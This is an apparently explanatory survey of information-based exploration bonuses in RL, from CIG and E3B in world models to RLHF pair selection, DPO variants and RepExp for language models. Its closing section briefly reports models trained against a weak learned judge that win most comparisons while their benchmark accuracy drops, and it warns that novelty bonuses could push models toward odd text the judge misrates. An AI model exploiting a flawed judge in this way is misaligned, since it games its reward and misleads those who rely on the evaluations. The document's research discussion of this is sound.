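RFIG updates V only after a whole batch, so five visits to the same new place within one batch can all earn the full bonus. Conditional Information Gain (CIG), the method of Joseph and colleagues, avoids this double counting. The previous section described CIG's reward in terms of disagreement between networks, but the reward is also an elliptical bonus.

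Suppose M networks predict the next state, which has d coordinates. At step t, subtract the average prediction from each network's prediction, join the M differences into one long vector, and divide it by √M to get φ_t. Let V be σ²d Id plus the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier steps of the trajectory, where σ² is the noise variance. A standard matrix identity then turns the reward into

r_t = ln(σ²d) + ln(1 + φ_tᵀV⁻¹φ_t).

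This is a constant plus twice the linear-Gaussian information gain. Like E3B, CIG restarts V with each trajectory. But CIG's feature vectors measure ignorance and shrink as the networks come to agree, so the agent gets only a small bonus in regions it learned about in earlier episodes, which E3B cannot guarantee.

In the experiments, five networks made predictions inside DreamerV2, a learned model of the environment that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers. The algorithm works as follows:

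1. From a stored state, the current policy imagines a trajectory of 15 steps.
2. The algorithm computes the inner products between the vectors φ₁ to φ₁₅ and arranges them in a 15-by-15 matrix. It adds σ²d to the diagonal, estimating σ² from the ensemble's recent prediction errors.
3. It factors this matrix as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The reward for step t is 2 ln L_tt, which depends only on that step and the ones before it.
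4. It trains the policy on these rewards, uses the policy to collect real data, and trains the networks on the results.

CIG required less than 1% more arithmetic than Plan2Explore, though in practice it took about 10% longer to run.

Joseph and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot explores a maze. Without the deduction for earlier steps, the robot still explored the maze but learned more slowly. When they used the full covariance of the predictions instead of inner products summed over coordinates, a few steps could use up the available reward, and exploration stalled early.

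On a task chosen at random from the 12, CIG had an estimated chance of more than 79% of outscoring any given rival. It offered no advantage on Scene, an easy tabletop task, where Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage sooner. On a noisy button puzzle, the product of the E3B and Plan2Explore bonuses beat CIG, and Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation. E3B alone came last overall, but the imagined trajectories had only 15 steps, a disadvantage for a method designed for long real episodes.

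### When the features change

The formula ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) gives an information gain only if φ means the same thing throughout. A network that is still training can change what its features represent, while V still contains sums computed from the old ones. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the agent has visited room A 100 times and room B never. If the encoder represents A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), then V = diag(101, 1):

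| | φᵀV⁻¹φ for room A | φᵀV⁻¹φ for room B |
|---|---|---|
| With the original features | 0.0099 | 1 |
| After training swaps the two features | 1 | 0.0099 |

The agent has learned nothing new about either room, but it now treats the familiar room as new and the new room as familiar.

One remedy is to recompute V from stored data whenever the features change. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this for MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in features that the agent has to learn. In each round, the algorithm calculates both the covariance matrix and the bonus from the newly learned features. This removes the mismatch, but it would take a lot of computation with large networks and long histories.

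ACB instead slows the change in its features. It computes them with a second copy of the policy network, and each update moves that copy only a millionth of the way towards the current policy. Closing half the gap would take about 700,000 updates. E3B limits the effect of changing features by discarding V after each episode. RFIG never trains its random features, but the running averages that rescale its inputs do change, so old and new entries in V are still computed slightly differently.

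Even a freshly computed V assumes the current features are correct. If the encoder gives rooms A and B the same feature vector, 100 visits to A lower the bonus for B too, although the agent has never been there. A full Bayesian agent would also be unsure whether the two rooms were really alike, but V captures only uncertainty about the weights that multiply the features.

### Novelty without information

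The linear-Gaussian formula describes learning about an unknown function from noisy measurements of it. ACB, E3B and RFIG can compute their bonuses without specifying that function, because in this model the expected gain depends on the feature vectors and not on the measured values. Their bonuses indicate how much the agent would learn about a quantity that was linear in the features and measured with Gaussian noise of constant variance. That quantity may have little to do with the environment's dynamics.

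Suppose a television shows static, and each frame gives a feature vector of length 1 in a random direction, with D = 1,024 and λ = 1. After the agent has added 10,000 such frames to V, φᵀV⁻¹φ for the next one is still about 0.1. For a still picture added equally often, it is 0.0001. By this measure, static is about 1,000 times as novel, even if the agent has already learned that it is random. An inverse dynamics encoder can filter out static unrelated to the agent's actions, but it may not help if one of those actions changes the channel.

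The noise that Joseph and colleagues added to their grid worlds was controllable in this way, because one of the agent's actions randomly recoloured the floor or an object. CIG and Plan2Explore coped with it, unlike E3B and RND, because the predictions of networks trained on the same noise eventually converge to its average. But CIG assumes the same σ² everywhere, so it overestimates how much information an observation provides in unusually noisy states.

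They also measured how evenly each agent spread its visits over the grid within an episode. E3B spread its visits the most evenly, or nearly so, on five of the six grid-world tasks, but it was among the least successful agents on all six, even those without added noise. CIG spread its visits less evenly than E3B and had the most successes on five of the six tasks.

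## Information and uncertainty bonuses in training language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state and the whole response usually counts as a single action, so the problem resembles a bandit with an enormous number of arms. What the agent needs to explore depends on the source of its rewards.

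In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Here θ stands for the parameters of the reward model, and exploring means choosing which pairs to send to raters.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward is known once the model responds. The difficulty is producing a correct answer, and exploring means choosing which answers to sample. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), usually only the final answer earns a reward, and exploration comes mainly from random sampling, which developers adjust with a temperature setting or an entropy bonus. Both make responses more varied without regard to what the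 model has yet to learn.

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward of response y to prompt x is θᵀφ(x, y). A comparison between y and y′ depends only on the difference between their feature vectors, ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the rater prefers y with probability

p = ℓ(θᵀψ), where ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

is the logistic function. The rater's choice has entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If p̄ is the average of p under the agent's beliefs, the predictive form of the mutual information gives

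I = h(p̄) − E h(p).

Now expand h around p̄. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second derivative of h is −1/(p(1 − p)), so

I ≈ Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)).

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). A small uncertainty in the reward gap θᵀψ therefore produces an uncertainty in p that is p̄(1 − p̄) times as large. If the posterior covariance of θ is Σ, the gap has variance ψᵀΣψ, and

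I ≈ ½ p̄(1 − p̄) ψᵀΣψ.

This is half the logistic slope times the squared elliptical norm of the feature difference. In the linear-Gaussian case, the information is close to ½φᵀΣφ divided by the noise variance, so the slope replaces one over the noise variance. The approximation holds only for small uncertainties. A yes-or-no answer provides at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2 nats at even odds with a gap variance of 16.

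The slope matters most when one response is clearly better. In the table, the standard deviation of the reward gap is 0.4 for every pair:

| Predicted chance that y wins | Information (nats) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.0100 |
| 80% | 0.013 | 0.0041 |
| 95% | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

An elliptical bonus without the slope would be the same for all three pairs. Several methods instead choose the pair with the largest variance of p, which equals 2p̄(1 − p̄)I to second order. This rule favours close contests even more strongly than choosing by information does.

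### Which pairs to send to raters

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing a pair from 100 responses by Gemini Nano, a small Google model. An ensemble of ten small networks represented uncertainty about the reward, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters.

- Passive exploration sampled two responses at random.
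- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty.
- Infomax chose the pair with the largest variance of p across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling drew two networks from the ensemble and took the favourite response of each.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling, which performed best. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept gathering information whether or not it helped to find good responses. For example, it could use queries to determine exactly how bad a poor response was. Information-directed sampling is designed to avoid such wasted queries.

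Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. These queries trained only the reward model, and the language model stayed the same. The final system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward.

In a follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the same group (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained both models. They used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and an ensemble of 100 networks. The language model generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm sends the pair with the largest variance of p to a simulated rater. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

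With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this algorithm matched standard offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction came from several changes combined. Updating both models after every batch did much better than the offline method even without any measure of uncertainty, and adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented a collapse in performance that had limited earlier online methods. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold reduction is an extrapolation to an offline run with a billion comparisons, 5,000 times more than the largest one tested.

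Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed, but it is infomax, so it does not weigh information against regret. They do not test double Thompson sampling, so it is unclear whether infomax still does worse by comparison in this setting. The gap may be smaller because the candidates come from a language model that is improving, so fewer of them are poor responses not worth learning about.

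Other evidence suggests that the most informative pairs are not the best ones to train on. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models and used a large language model as the judge. It introduced two rules for choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the largest gap between the upper confidence limit on one response's quality and the lower limit on the other's. On average, the two rules outperformed infomax, double Thompson sampling and random choice for both reward models and fine-tuned language models. Their results were similar to or better than those of fixed selection rules, with as little as a sixth of the annotations.

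By the formula above, a pair with a large predicted gap has a small logistic slope, so its label gives little information about θ. Such a pair seems useful because it gives the language model a clear contrast to learn from. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) addresses only the narrower goal of learning the preferences, and derives a problem-specific bound on the number of labels.

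In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on four models with up to seven billion parameters. It barely improved win rates over random selection, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help a fragile two-billion-parameter model. With one judge, that model's average benchmark accuracy stayed level under active selection but fell by 9.6 points under random selection, with very large differences between runs.

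However, the method in this test does not measure information gain. It chooses prompts for which the language model's responses have high entropy, which can mean only that there are many good ways to answer. From these, it takes the pairs with the largest implied reward gap, where the slope of the logistic function is smallest. The result is therefore a reason for caution about easily computed substitutes for uncertainty, but it does not show how well a good ensemble would have done.

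### Putting the bonus in the training objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

τ ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence from π₀. Several methods add an exploration bonus to this objective to make the model try new responses.

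Some of these bonuses have no effect. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyse a type that trains the reward model to raise the highest value any policy could achieve after the penalty. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt increases this bonus without changing the predicted comparisons or the trained policy. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already produces often. Their corrected version favours responses that are rare under the reference model, and it generally did better than training without a bonus. However, rarity is only a proxy for uncertainty, because nonsensical responses are also rare.

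In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty from past comparisons instead. Their method, DEPO, averages a frozen model's last-layer hidden states (internal activations) over the tokens of a response, then projects the average to 512 dimensions to get φ. The bonus for a pair is the usual elliptical bonus, b = β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V is built from the ψ of past comparisons.

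V does not include the logistic slope, so β must be large enough to cover the smallest possible slope. If θ has length at most S and ψ has length at most 1, the smallest slope is ℓ(S)(1 − ℓ(S)), and β is proportional to its inverse. For S = 5, the inverse is about 150, compared with 4 when both options are equally likely to be preferred.

The theory bounds preference regret, the amount by which the current model's chance of winning a comparison falls short of the best policy's. Without further assumptions, the exploration part of the bound is of order e^(O(S)) d√T, up to logarithms. A second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), plus a term that does not grow with T, if ψ has an average squared component of at least γ in every direction. This second bound can improve on the first only by logarithmic factors, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. Because ψ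 has length at most 1, its squared components in d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

The algorithm they ran also differs from the one in the theory. For each stored pair, it adds a multiple of

ℓ(τ ln[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] + b)

to the DPO objective. Since b is a fixed number for each pair, it affects training only by changing the slope of ℓ. The slope is steepest at zero, so if the model still gives y′ its original probability, a larger b weakens the push towards y′. It strengthens the push only if the model has already made y′ less likely by a sufficient margin. This could stop the model from rejecting a response too early, which is one of the paper's aims, but it does not reward uncertainty in general.

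The effect is also small. The implementation sets β to 0.02 divided by the median of √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) over past pairs, so a typical b is about 0.02 however much the model has learned. A bonus of that size changes the slope by at most about 2%. POPO, one of the baselines, uses a similar term without b. The table shows the results after three rounds of training, with Llama-3-8B for the win rates and a Qwen coding model for the programming tasks:

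| Method | Win rate, training-like prompts | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | Easy code problems solved | Medium code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 | 57.6% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 | 58.4% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% |

The same reward model supplied the training preferences and determined the two win rates, on which DEPO leads POPO by less than one percentage point. DEPO's lead on code is larger, but Zhang and colleagues report no error margins for it, and a typical bonus of 0.02 seems too small to explain it. DEPO's comparisons covered the feature space somewhat more evenly than the other methods' comparisons. Doubling the weight of the whole exploration term cut the win rate on general prompts to 89.6%, below plain DPO's.

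### Why greedy training often works

RLHF may need a bonus less than other bandit problems do. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent using its current estimates, without any bonus, has regret that grows only as ln T. Their objective includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for that objective gives every response at least e^(−1/τ) times its probability under the reference model, where τ is the weight of the penalty. The agent therefore never completely stops trying any response, whereas the lock-out examples for bandits depend on the agent no longer trying some action.

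The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller, because the regret bound contains a factor of e^(1/τ). This factor is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.03, the value in DEPO's main experiments, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ for rewards on this scale.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response that the reward model ranks highest. The total regret from choosing that response never exceeds a fixed bound if the true reward function is among the candidates and, under every candidate, the best response beats all others by a fixed margin. Kang also notes that this kind of training only reweights responses the original model could already produce. A correct proof with a one-in-a-billion probability may count as possible in the theory but never appear in training.

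### Novel answers to questions with checkable solutions

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use an elliptical bonus to find such answers. They compute features from hidden states in the same way as DEPO, which took the method from them. Their algorithm, RepExp, first works without any training:

1. The model generates a large pool of answers to a question.
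2. RepExp picks one at random and adds its φφᵀ to V.
3. It picks the answer with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ, updates V and repeats.
4. A checker tests the selected answers.

With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, RepExp made checking over 50% more efficient than random selection did on four sets of mathematics and coding problems. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. In a test with protein sequences, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240 for random selection, although "plausible" meant a high score from a structure-prediction model rather than a laboratory result. RepExp reduces checking but not computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool of candidates.

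A variant without a pool adds the square-root bonus to the score of each possible next token, which steers a new answer away from earlier ones. This variant solved fewer hard mathematics problems than ordinary sampling when few answers were generated, but more once the number of answers exceeded roughly 500 to 650.

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add a multiple of φᵀV⁻¹φ to the reward in GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward. V includes the answer being scored. If u is the answer's squared elliptical norm before it is added to V, the bonus is proportional to u/(1 + u), which stays between 0 and 1 and ranks answers in the same order as the linear-Gaussian information gain. But V is reset for each batch, so the bonus compares an answer only with others in its group and, like E3B's bonus, does not fade as the model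 learns.

The usual measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ordinary GRPO raises it for small k but can lower it for large k, because the model's answers become too alike. RepExp prevented this loss but did slightly worse for small k. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 80 samples from the RepExp model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 from the GRPO model. The RepExp model's answers were also less likely under the original model. The higher pass@k suggests that some of this new variety led to correct solutions, which the lower likelihood alone would not show.

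### When the bonus pays for odd text

An elliptical bonus can reward incoherent text, just as it can reward static on a television. RepExp improved on random selection with four of five ways of generating the pool. The exception was high-temperature sampling, where Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct. Weak models gained nothing from RepExp or got worse, possibly because their hidden states don't reflect meaningful differences well.

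A bonus carries a further risk when every answer in a group is wrong. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Adding a bonus provides a signal, which helps if unusual attempts tend to be closer to a solution. But the original version of GRPO divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. If the rewards differ only in their bonuses, the weight on the bonus cancels out, and even a tiny bonus pushes the model towards its most unusual wrong answers as strongly as a large one would.

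A reliable checker limits the damage, because odd text that fails the check receives no more than the bonus. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without such a checker. A learned judge can give odd text a high score. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, models trained against a small, weak judge often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points, even when the pairs were random. A bonus for unusual responses could push a model further toward text that the judge was never trained to assess.
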